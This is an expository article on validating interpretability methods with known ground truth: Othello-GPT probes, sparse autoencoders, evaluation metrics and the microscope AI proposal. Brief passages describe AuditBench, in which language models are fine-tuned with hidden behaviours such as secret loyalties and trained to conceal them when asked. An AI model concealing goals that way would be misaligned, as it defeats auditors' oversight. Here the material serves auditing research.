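# Confirming Expected Structure and Discovering Unexpected Structure in Neural Networks with Known Ground Truth

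## Planted testbeds, probes and the microscope AI proposal

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. This makes interpretability methods hard to test. If a researcher reports that part of a language model tracks the tense of a sentence, there is usually no independent record of the model's contents to check this against. Researchers therefore often work on networks where part of the answer is known in advance.

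In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one such network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a straight line. The network, Othello-GPT, is a small relative of the GPT language models. It learned to predict a legal next move only from lists of moves such as A4 or H6, with no rules, no picture of the board, and nothing to indicate that C4 lies below B4. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of past games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues withheld every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree.

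Those lists don't include the colour of the disc on each tile, but a short program can compute it from the moves. Researchers therefore know the exact board at every point of every game, and can test whether the network's internal numbers contain the same information.

### Testbeds and answer keys

Those internal numbers are the network's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for a given input. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and at each one a vector of 512 numbers summarises the game up to the latest move.

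A planted testbed is a network or dataset whose designer knows some of its structure, so that other people's claims about it can be checked. The answer key is the list of structures used to grade those claims, and the analyst is the person, team or AI agent that makes them. For Othello-GPT, the answer key is the state of each tile (empty, black or white). The word "planted" fits only loosely here, because nobody built a representation of the board into the network. Li and colleagues chose a game whose state they could compute, but they did not know whether training would produce any representation of it.

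In testbeds like Othello-GPT, a model learns from data generated by a rule-governed world. In others, the designer fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model until it has a chosen behaviour or follows a hidden rule. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models this way. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and additional training makes it less likely to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates each model and submits ten predictions, and a language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour.

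Other testbeds contain no network, only a synthetic dataset with hidden mechanisms. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which has 351 mechanisms planted across 15 large tables on subjects such as finance and health. In one illustrative mechanism, a gap of more than 47 days since a customer's last purchase raises the probability of losing that customer by six percentage points. The analyst knows which column is the outcome, but not which of the other 53 to 65 variables matter or how many mechanisms there are. The designer keeps the causal model that generated the table and checks a claim by setting the relevant variable to a chosen value in that model and measuring what happens to the outcome.

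Testbeds differ in how much of the network their ground truth covers. When researchers compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, as Sharkey and colleagues describe, the ground truth covers the whole mechanism. For Othello-GPT it covers only the board, and for an AuditBench model only one behaviour, so it can't be used to check findings about anything else those networks learned.

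### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, trained with labels, that reads a named variable from activations. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether Othello-GPT represents the state of tile E6. The analyst runs the network on many partial games and saves the activation x from one layer for each. The short program supplies the true state of E6 in each game, and these states serve as labels. The analyst then fits a function from activations to labels. For a linear probe the function is

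p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights with three rows, one for each possible state of the tile, and 512 columns. Multiplying W by x gives three scores, each a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The softmax step exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into three probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W so that the correct state receives as much probability as possible, while Othello-GPT itself stays fixed. Li and colleagues used 80% of their examples for this fitting and measured errors on the remaining 20%. Their linear probes did poorly and probes with an extra nonlinear layer did well, though *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same network.

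To train a probe, an analyst has to choose the variable, list its possible values, pick a layer and label every training example. Sharkey and colleagues therefore conclude that probing cannot reveal unexpected concepts, only ones the analyst was already looking for.

A probe detects correlation, so the information it finds in the activations may be information that the network never uses. Researchers usually check this with an intervention, deliberately changing a variable or activation and measuring what follows. In the Othello case, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified a tile as black instead of white, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

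### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to small language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. The directions can overlap without much interference if only a few properties are present in any one input.

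The autoencoder tries to find those directions. It rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum,

x ≈ x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

in which the f's are directions that the autoencoder learns and the c's are non-negative strengths, most of them zero for any given input. A feature is one such direction together with its strength on each input. Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths times a constant α, so it penalizes reconstructions that use many features or use them strongly. The constant sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. When α is zero, nothing in the loss encourages sparsity, and when it is very large, the autoencoder leaves out most of the activation. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every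 f, because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Here the analyst chooses the layer, the text to run the model on, the value of α and the number of directions, which in one of Cunningham and colleagues' settings was twice the length of the activation vector. The analyst doesn't name any variables in advance, and the names given afterwards can be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and describe the feature. They then measured the correlation between the activations predicted from that description and the real ones. A description of one feature as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. The description of another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so it had no predictive value.

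Later versions of the method control sparsity in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number K of features for each input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the learned directions match the structure that generated the data. They cite a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known directions, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K at 20 and 23.4% with K at 50. An analyst studying a language model does not know the right K in advance. So a sparse autoencoder does not require a hypothesis about a particular variable, but it still depends on general assumptions about how networks store information.

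### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Researchers often use four measures to grade probes, features and analysts' claims. For example, a probe might score ten Othello positions for how likely tile E6 is to be black, when the tile is black in four of them. From the highest score to the lowest, the positions are: black, black, not, black, not, not, black, not, not, not. In this example, the analyst counts the top five as "black".

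| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the flagged items that are correct | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of the true items that were flagged | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.67 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random true item outranks a random false one | 20 of 24 pairs = 0.83 |

Precision, recall and F1 change if the analyst flags the top three positions instead of the top five, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) stays the same because it depends only on the ranking. The curve plots recall against the share of false items that are flagged as the cut-off moves. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

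The same arithmetic applies to claims about a network or dataset. Precision is then the share of an analyst's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the answer key that the analyst found. If a claim has to match the answer key, a true claim about something the designer left out lowers precision as much as a false one. *Searching for What Matters* avoids this for precision by testing each claim on the causal model, whether or not it is on the list, though recall still counts only the planted mechanisms. HypAgent, the AI agent presented in that paper, reached a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51, for an F1 of 0.49. AuditBench is more lenient towards error, since nine wrong predictions are not penalized if the tenth is right, but it gives no credit for a correct observation about some other property of the model.

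### Microscope AI

Much interpretability work aims to catch faults in a model before deployment. Microscope AI is a proposal to use the same tools to learn about the world from what a model has learned.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described microscope AI in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on 1 November 2019. Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity, at the time. Hubinger presented the post as his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah accepted it as pretty accurate and credited the term "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata. The proposal responds to a worry about agents, meaning AI systems that act directly in the world. Instead of building an agent, developers would train a predictive model on a large body of data, inspect its internals to see what it had learned, and use those insights to inform human decisions.

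Olah illustrates the idea with Google Translate. Someone using it as a tool wants the translated sentence. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, and that knowledge would make it valuable even if nobody used it to translate a sentence.

Olah did not expect microscopes to compete well with agents, and he placed more weight on other uses of interpretability, chiefly auditing. The post describes an early planted testbed for auditing, called the "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher must work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The game tests only the ability to find a deliberate change.

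Hubinger gave the proposal a more definite form in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). It has two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data of interest, and use transparency tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation, that is, not searching for ways to reach some objective.
2. Inspect the trained model with the same tools to find out what it has picked up about the data, and let people base their decisions on that knowledge.

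Hubinger had doubts about both. It may be impossible to separate modelling from optimisation, since a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some kind of search. It was also unknown how much effort it would take to extract what a model has learned. Even if a microscope greatly improved human understanding, that understanding would help little with fine motor control or with huge numbers of small decisions. He thought the proposal was better suited to cases where people make a few important decisions, such as running a company or directing research.

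The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues keeps the second step but omits the check for optimisation. They describe microscope AI as training a network to model a dataset, then applying interpretability techniques to gain insight into the "(potentially novel) predictors" it has found. The aim is now scientific discovery rather than avoiding dangerous agents, and the alternative is now statistical analysis, which they say depends on human priors and typically assumes linear relationships. They say current methods already allow versions of microscope AI, and their examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

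The same review divides interpretability into two approaches. Concept-based work, such as probing, starts from a concept and looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Reverse engineering starts from the parts and tries to work out what they do, which is how analysts use sparse autoencoders. Researchers can grade either approach against an answer key, but the key can list only what its designer thought of. A probe that read every tile of every board without error would establish that the board is present in Othello-GPT's activations, but not what else those 512 numbers contain. It is unclear whether a method's success at finding variables that somebody has named is evidence that it can find variables nobody has named.

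## What makes a structure anticipated

A structure is anticipated if somebody specified it before the analysis, in a hypothesis, in training labels or in an answer key. It is unanticipated if nobody did and the analysis revealed it. This is a matter of degree and depends on whose expectations count. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for properties of news headlines that predict clicks, and found that headlines about discomfort or embarrassment get more. Two years earlier, Robertson and colleagues had found that negative words raise engagement with the same set of headlines. An analyst who knew that study would have half expected the result about embarrassment, but one who didn't might not have thought of it.

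### Five levels of prior specification

These levels run from the most specification to the least.

1. The analyst has the variable and its labels. A probe for the state of tile E6 is the standard case. The analyst still has to find out whether the network stores the variable, where, and in what form.
2. The grader holds a list of candidates. The analyst may never see the list, but only findings that match it count, as when researchers count how many of Othello-GPT's features correspond to listed properties of the board.
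3. The analyst knows what kind of thing to look for. An AuditBench investigator, for example, looks for one hidden behaviour without knowing which.
4. The analyst has only an outcome to explain. Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, takes a collection of texts with a value attached to each, such as a click rate, and returns descriptions of what predicts that value.
5. The analyst has no particular question. Cunningham and colleagues' feature for the letter W turned up in a search of this kind.

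The levels measure how much people specified, not how hard the search was. A feature for the letter W is easy to recognise, and a probe can fail to detect a variable the analyst has defined exactly.

The grader can also have a more specific description of the structure than the analyst has. In one test, Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, such as roads in the north-eastern United States. HypotheSAEs received the articles and the marks but not the topics, and the graders compared its answers with the topics. It matched two exactly and came close on the other three, for instance proposing New York State highways instead of north-eastern roads. Its mean F1 was 0.58, against 0.48 for the best alternative, a topic model called BERTopic. The five topics count as anticipated because the test is the most specific description anyone wrote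 down beforehand, even if the analyst never saw it.

Some cases fall between levels. HypotheSAEs uses a statistical model to select the features that best predict the outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes that selection account for other variables that the researcher lists. An analyst of headlines could list the subject of each article, and the search would then favour concepts that predict clicks among articles on the same subject. That analyst has specified more than an outcome but has not named any candidate answer.

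### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a simpler, two-way version of this distinction to defend sparse autoencoders. Several negative results had made researchers doubt the method, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it would give it lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. In some tasks the concept is an input, as when an analyst asks whether a text mentions dogs or tries to make a model less sycophantic. In others it is an output, as when an analyst asks which concepts predict clicks.

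They place two large negative studies in the input group. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and compared them with five standard methods that used the original activations. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with the feature probes included and once without. With plenty of balanced data, the feature probes were picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The feature probes also brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, the feature probes often did worse than logistic regression on the original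 activations. For example, one feature that responded to "living room" in English was not active at all on the French translation.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering (changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept). They sampled 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model judged whether the steered responses included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection. Peng and colleagues also put a negative result on unlearning in this group, because the researchers in that study chose in advance which knowledge to remove.

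On the output side, their main example is HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues ran on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. The method proposed 20 hypotheses for each dataset, and a language model marked which texts in a held-out sample fitted each one. Forty-five of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant predictors of the outcome, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three alternative methods. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues also compared HypotheSAEs with an earlier study's list of 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. After they controlled for those phrases, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run remained significant.

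The same five researchers wrote *Position* and HypotheSAEs, so the central positive example in *Position* is their own work. HypotheSAEs trains its autoencoder on text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole passages, and its findings are about headlines and speeches. It is evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal patterns in a dataset, not that they can reveal how a network computes its outputs. The other main example in *Position*, by Lindsey and colleagues, concerns the internal workings of a language model.

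### Three meanings of "unknown"

In a footnote to *Position*, Peng and colleagues explain that a concept counts as unknown if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. Nearly all the HypotheSAEs results are of this type.

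"Unknown" can also describe a concept that nobody has named, which is much harder to demonstrate with the same tools. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something that a natural-language description can express, and a language model writes the descriptions. If a network used a category for which people have no words, the description would probably fit the feature badly. Movva and colleagues note that a poor fit can occur either because no good description exists or because the language model failed to find it. A low score alone therefore can't show whether a feature represents an unnamed concept, has no clear meaning, or represents a familiar concept that was badly described.

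In other cases the variable is familiar, but the network encodes or computes it in an unexpected way. Peng and colleagues describe Lindsey and colleagues' analysis of a language model adding 36 and 59. One feature responded to adding numbers near 40 and 50, another to a final digit of 5, and together they produced 95. Any answer key for an arithmetic model would list the sum, but the key's designer might well not have anticipated this way of computing it.

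Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, an analyst who finds that surprise predicts clicks has chosen from concepts people already have, so the result does not show that the same method would recover a concept people lack.

### Whether the sorting explains the results

Peng and colleagues classify the pattern and offer reasons for it. One reason is that a sparse autoencoder only approximates each activation, so its features carry less information than the original. That may explain why feature probes perform worse than ordinary ones, but the loss doesn't depend on whether anyone knew the concept in advance. An analyst searching for something new also can't use whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

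Language models are trained extensively to follow instructions, so prompting for a concept by name is a very effective way to get it. But an analyst must already have a concept in mind to write the prompt, or to collect labelled examples. On this view, sparse autoencoders look better at discovery partly because their strongest competitors can't be used for it.

They also argue that discovery tolerates unreliable features. Suppose a feature is active on only half of the headlines that mention surprise. It would make a poor detector, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis, and the analyst could then check every headline for surprise directly and ignore the feature. This gives a real reason to expect better results in discovery, provided that the description of the feature is roughly right. Movva and colleagues work out how right it has to be. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and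 Ẑ be 1 when a text fits the description, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature, and S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the description. They prove that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision and recall here measure how well the description and the feature agree. Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.30, and the feature and its description are each present in 10% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so the description must have a score of at least 0.19. If both fall to 0.7, δ is about 0.33, which is larger than the feature's score, so the bound no longer guarantees that the description has a positive score.

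Automatic descriptions of features are sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An analyst who relied on that description would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the feature. Checking the description against new texts would reveal the mistake but not the correct description.

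Better descriptions can also improve results on known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found this for steering in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and matched features to tags by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag. With the best-matching features, steering on several forums came close to the score that *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. The comparison with *AxBench* is not exact, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, adjusted the steering strength for each feature, and used simpler labels that also raised the scores for prompting. Still, sparse autoencoders did far better than in the earlier study, even though every concept was known in advance. Part of the negative result on steering therefore seems to have come from how researchers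 chose and labelled the features. Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for known concepts too.

Sparse autoencoders have no clear advantage on some discovery tasks, such as model diffing, in which an analyst compares two models' responses to the same prompts to find how they differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoder features for this and reported, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) adapted that method and compared it with a pipeline in which a language model reads the pairs of responses, lists differences and groups them. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, on how often the reported differences appeared and on how interesting they were. The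 language model's descriptions were usually more abstract. For example, it reported that one version of Gemini used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried discovery, which the sorting in *Position* leaves out. In a dataset of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one sparse autoencoder feature was active on sentences that were labelled grammatical but contained errors, which suggested that many labels were wrong. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted the label in 25% of cases. In a second dataset, which contained human and ChatGPT text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression on the original activations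 could identify both problems, so they concluded that the sparse autoencoder was not necessary.

That conclusion may go too far. In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to find the problem, and tested logistic regression only once they knew what to look for. The test shows that logistic regression contained the evidence, but not that anyone would have noticed it there. They also mention that features may have an advantage, because a single classifier provides one direction to interpret, while a sparse autoencoder can provide many separate ones.

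Whether the structure was anticipated therefore partly explains the results. When nobody can name the concept, the methods competing with sparse autoencoders are weaker, and analysts can correct some of the autoencoders' errors before relying on the result. However, the negative and positive studies also differ in their data, competing methods and measures of success. None of these studies gave two groups of analysts the same task and told only one group which concept to look for, so the effect of knowing the concept cannot be separated from the effects of these other differences.

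### Blinding, unsupervised training and exploratory analysis

Anticipation is different from blinding, which means keeping the answer from the person who is looking for it. In Olah's auditing game the search is blind, but the researcher who altered the network specified the alteration, so a successful search finds an anticipated structure. Researchers can also find an unanticipated structure when the search is not blind. Kempf and colleagues knew that one of their models had been trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice, and the language-model pipeline also reported that the model's answers had become much shorter, which was not part of the planted behaviour. Kempf and colleagues measured the lengths and found an average of 68 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 496 for the original model.

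A second model was trained to assume that the user was female. Neither method found this assumption. Both instead reported that the model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. These differences were real, but a grader whose answer key listed only the gender assumption would have given no credit for them.

A finding can be anticipated even if the method trains without labels, because people can specify the possible answers later. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and then names each feature by comparing it with the words in a large vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no word for a feature's visual property, the feature gets the name of something else. A method that uses labels can also lead to an unexpected finding, as with the classifier for human and AI text, whose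 labels had nothing to do with full stops.

The closest parallel in statistics is the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory data analysis, which the statistician John Tukey promoted from 1970 and set out in a 1977 book. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher tests a hypothesis chosen before seeing the data, while in exploratory analysis, the researcher looks through the data for patterns that might suggest hypotheses. In a textbook example about restaurant tips, a regression model shows that larger parties tip a slightly lower percentage. Although nobody collected the data to study rounding, a histogram with narrow bins also shows peaks at whole and half dollars, because customers round their tips.

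Tukey thought statisticians emphasized confirmation too much, but he also warned against using the same data to explore and to confirm. A search through many possible patterns will turn up some that exist only by chance, and the data that suggested a pattern can't provide an independent test of it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies this logic to text by pairing a method for generating many hypotheses with a separate method for testing them. HypotheSAEs also separates the two steps, testing its hypotheses on held-out texts.

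A structure is anticipated if someone had already specified it. This differs from Tukey's distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis, which depends on when a hypothesis appears relative to the data that test it. HypotheSAEs recovered the Wikipedia topics through exploratory analysis, but the graders already had a list of those topics. The finding about embarrassing headlines also came from an exploratory search, and it was no more anticipated after it passed a confirmatory test on new headlines.

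### How much a prompt gives away

The instructions an analyst receives can contain a large part of the answer. Suppose a model has exactly one of 14 hidden behaviours, all equally likely, and the analyst has the full list. Identifying the behaviour takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8, bits of information. If the analyst may submit ten different guesses, choosing ten items from the list without examining the model will include the right one 10/14 of the time, or 71%. A success with ten guesses is therefore weak evidence that the analyst learned anything, because narrowing 14 possibilities to ten provides only about half a bit of information.

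If the analyst has no list and 14,000 behaviours seem equally plausible, identifying the right one takes about 13.8 bits, and ten blind guesses succeed 0.07% of the time. Giving the analyst the list of 14 supplies ten of those bits before they look at the model.

AuditBench also uses 14 behaviours and ten guesses, but the 71% does not estimate chance performance there, because it assumes that the investigator has the list of behaviours. Real candidates are also not equally likely. An investigator who knows what AI safety researchers worry about could guess flattery or deception sooner than, say, a preference for rivers over lakes. One way to measure this advantage would be to give some investigators the same instructions but no access to the model, and count how often they guess correctly.

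## Probing for a variable the analyst has named

The Othello-GPT experiments belong to the level where analysts specify the most beforehand. They confirmed that the network represents the board, which the analysts had named in advance. They also led to a finding about how the network stores the board, which the first set of labels had not specified.

### The board as 64 labels

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network from random starting weights. One learned from the random games, and the other from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they held back. The championship version had far less data, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other. Both versions used a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. (The four centre tiles are full from the start.)

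At each layer, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 tiles to classify it as empty, black or white. Their linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Most of that improvement could come from telling empty tiles from full ones, which is easy because a tile is full once its name has appeared in the list of moves. A probe that did this perfectly and guessed the colour of the full tiles at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, so the linear probes learned little about colour.

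Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe,

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

where W₂ turns the activation x into a set of intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ turns the result into three scores. The extra step lets the probe respond to combinations of properties as well as to weighted sums. These are the error rates in per cent for the network trained on random games, next to those for an untrained network with random weights:

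| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The nonlinear probes' lowest error rate on the championship version was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

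### Editing the represented board

Li and colleagues used interventions to test whether the network uses this information. To change tile E6 from white to black, for example, the analyst keeps the nonlinear probe fixed and adjusts the activation x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where B′ is the board with E6 changed to black, L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α sets the size of each step.

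Editing the activation at one layer is not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the edited tile had returned to its original colour by the next layer. They therefore edited the activation at layer 4 and again at each later layer through the last.

If the edited board B′ allows N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move in the top N and each legal move missing from it as an error. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in real play, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. The unedited network's predictions, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68. On 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards are a stricter test because they cannot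 have appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised which moves go with them.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same trained network but relabelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours" in the paper, "theirs" here). Nanda had first reported the result in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and estimated that its core results took about 20 hours of work.

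Two moves show how the labellings differ. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters mark rows and numbers mark columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies at E6, which encloses the black disc on E5 and turns it white.

| Tile | After C5, white to move | After E6, black to move |
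|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, "theirs" | black, "mine" |
| E4 | white, "mine" | white, "theirs" |
| E5 | black, "theirs" | white, "theirs" |

The discs on D4 and E4 kept their colours, but their relative labels changed because the turn passed to the other player. The disc on E5 changed colour and kept its label.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, so they carry the same information. A linear probe, however, may be unable to make the conversion. For an occupied tile, let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when r and s are equal, so its colour is the product rs. Suppose the activations contain r and s as separate directions but do not contain their product. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form

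ar + bs + k

which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases in which the disc is black give a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to 2k > 0. The two cases in which it is white give a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which add up to 2k < 0. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded with the same labels.

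With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With labels for black and white, linear probes peaked at 75.0% and nonlinear probes at 98.7%. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the components that bring information from earlier moves into the current position) that attended only to one player's moves, so their pattern alternated from turn to turn. This is separate evidence for a relative encoding, because it doesn't depend on the probe's labels.

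Interventions became simpler too. Each label in a linear probe has its own direction d in activation space, so the analyst can change a tile by adding a multiple of that direction at every layer:

x′ = x + αd

When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc this way, an average of 0.10 errors remained, about the same as the 0.12 from the gradient method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Without any edit, the average was about 2.7 in both tests.

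### What a high probe score shows

A high score shows that an analyst can decode the variable from the activations with that kind of probe, but not that the network computed the variable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common worry about Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes, that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board from the moves. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on the untrained network, which partly answers this worry. But training might also have arranged the moves in a form that made the board easier for a probe to compute.

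Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. Li and colleagues' baseline keeps the labels and changes the network, whereas a control task keeps the network and changes the labels. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model. The analyst assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and relabels the whole text accordingly. The network has no reason to represent these made-up categories, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is

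selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only five points, so its high score is weak evidence about the network. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes with similar accuracy.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs depending on context, while the control task gives each word the same label everywhere. This makes the control a different and simpler kind of problem, one that rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task,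 only about 20 points below its score on the real one, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective probe.

One remedy is to design a control that tests for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will be effective when inserted into another run. Early states are effective more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

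Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied a similar idea to Othello-GPT. He trained a predictor that receives no activations, only facts such as which player placed a disc on each tile and how long ago. It never works out any flips, yet it was right about 80% of the time for black, white and empty. He then measured how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share of gap = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

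The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% against a baseline of 81% and closed 92% of the gap. This is good evidence that the network computes flips, since a linear probe cannot compute them from a list of moves.

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89% accuracy, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues' best accuracy was 98.3%, which would close roughly 90% of the gap from the same baseline. Garg trained his probe on about 4,700 positions per tile, fewer than they had used, so his lower figure does not necessarily weaken their result.

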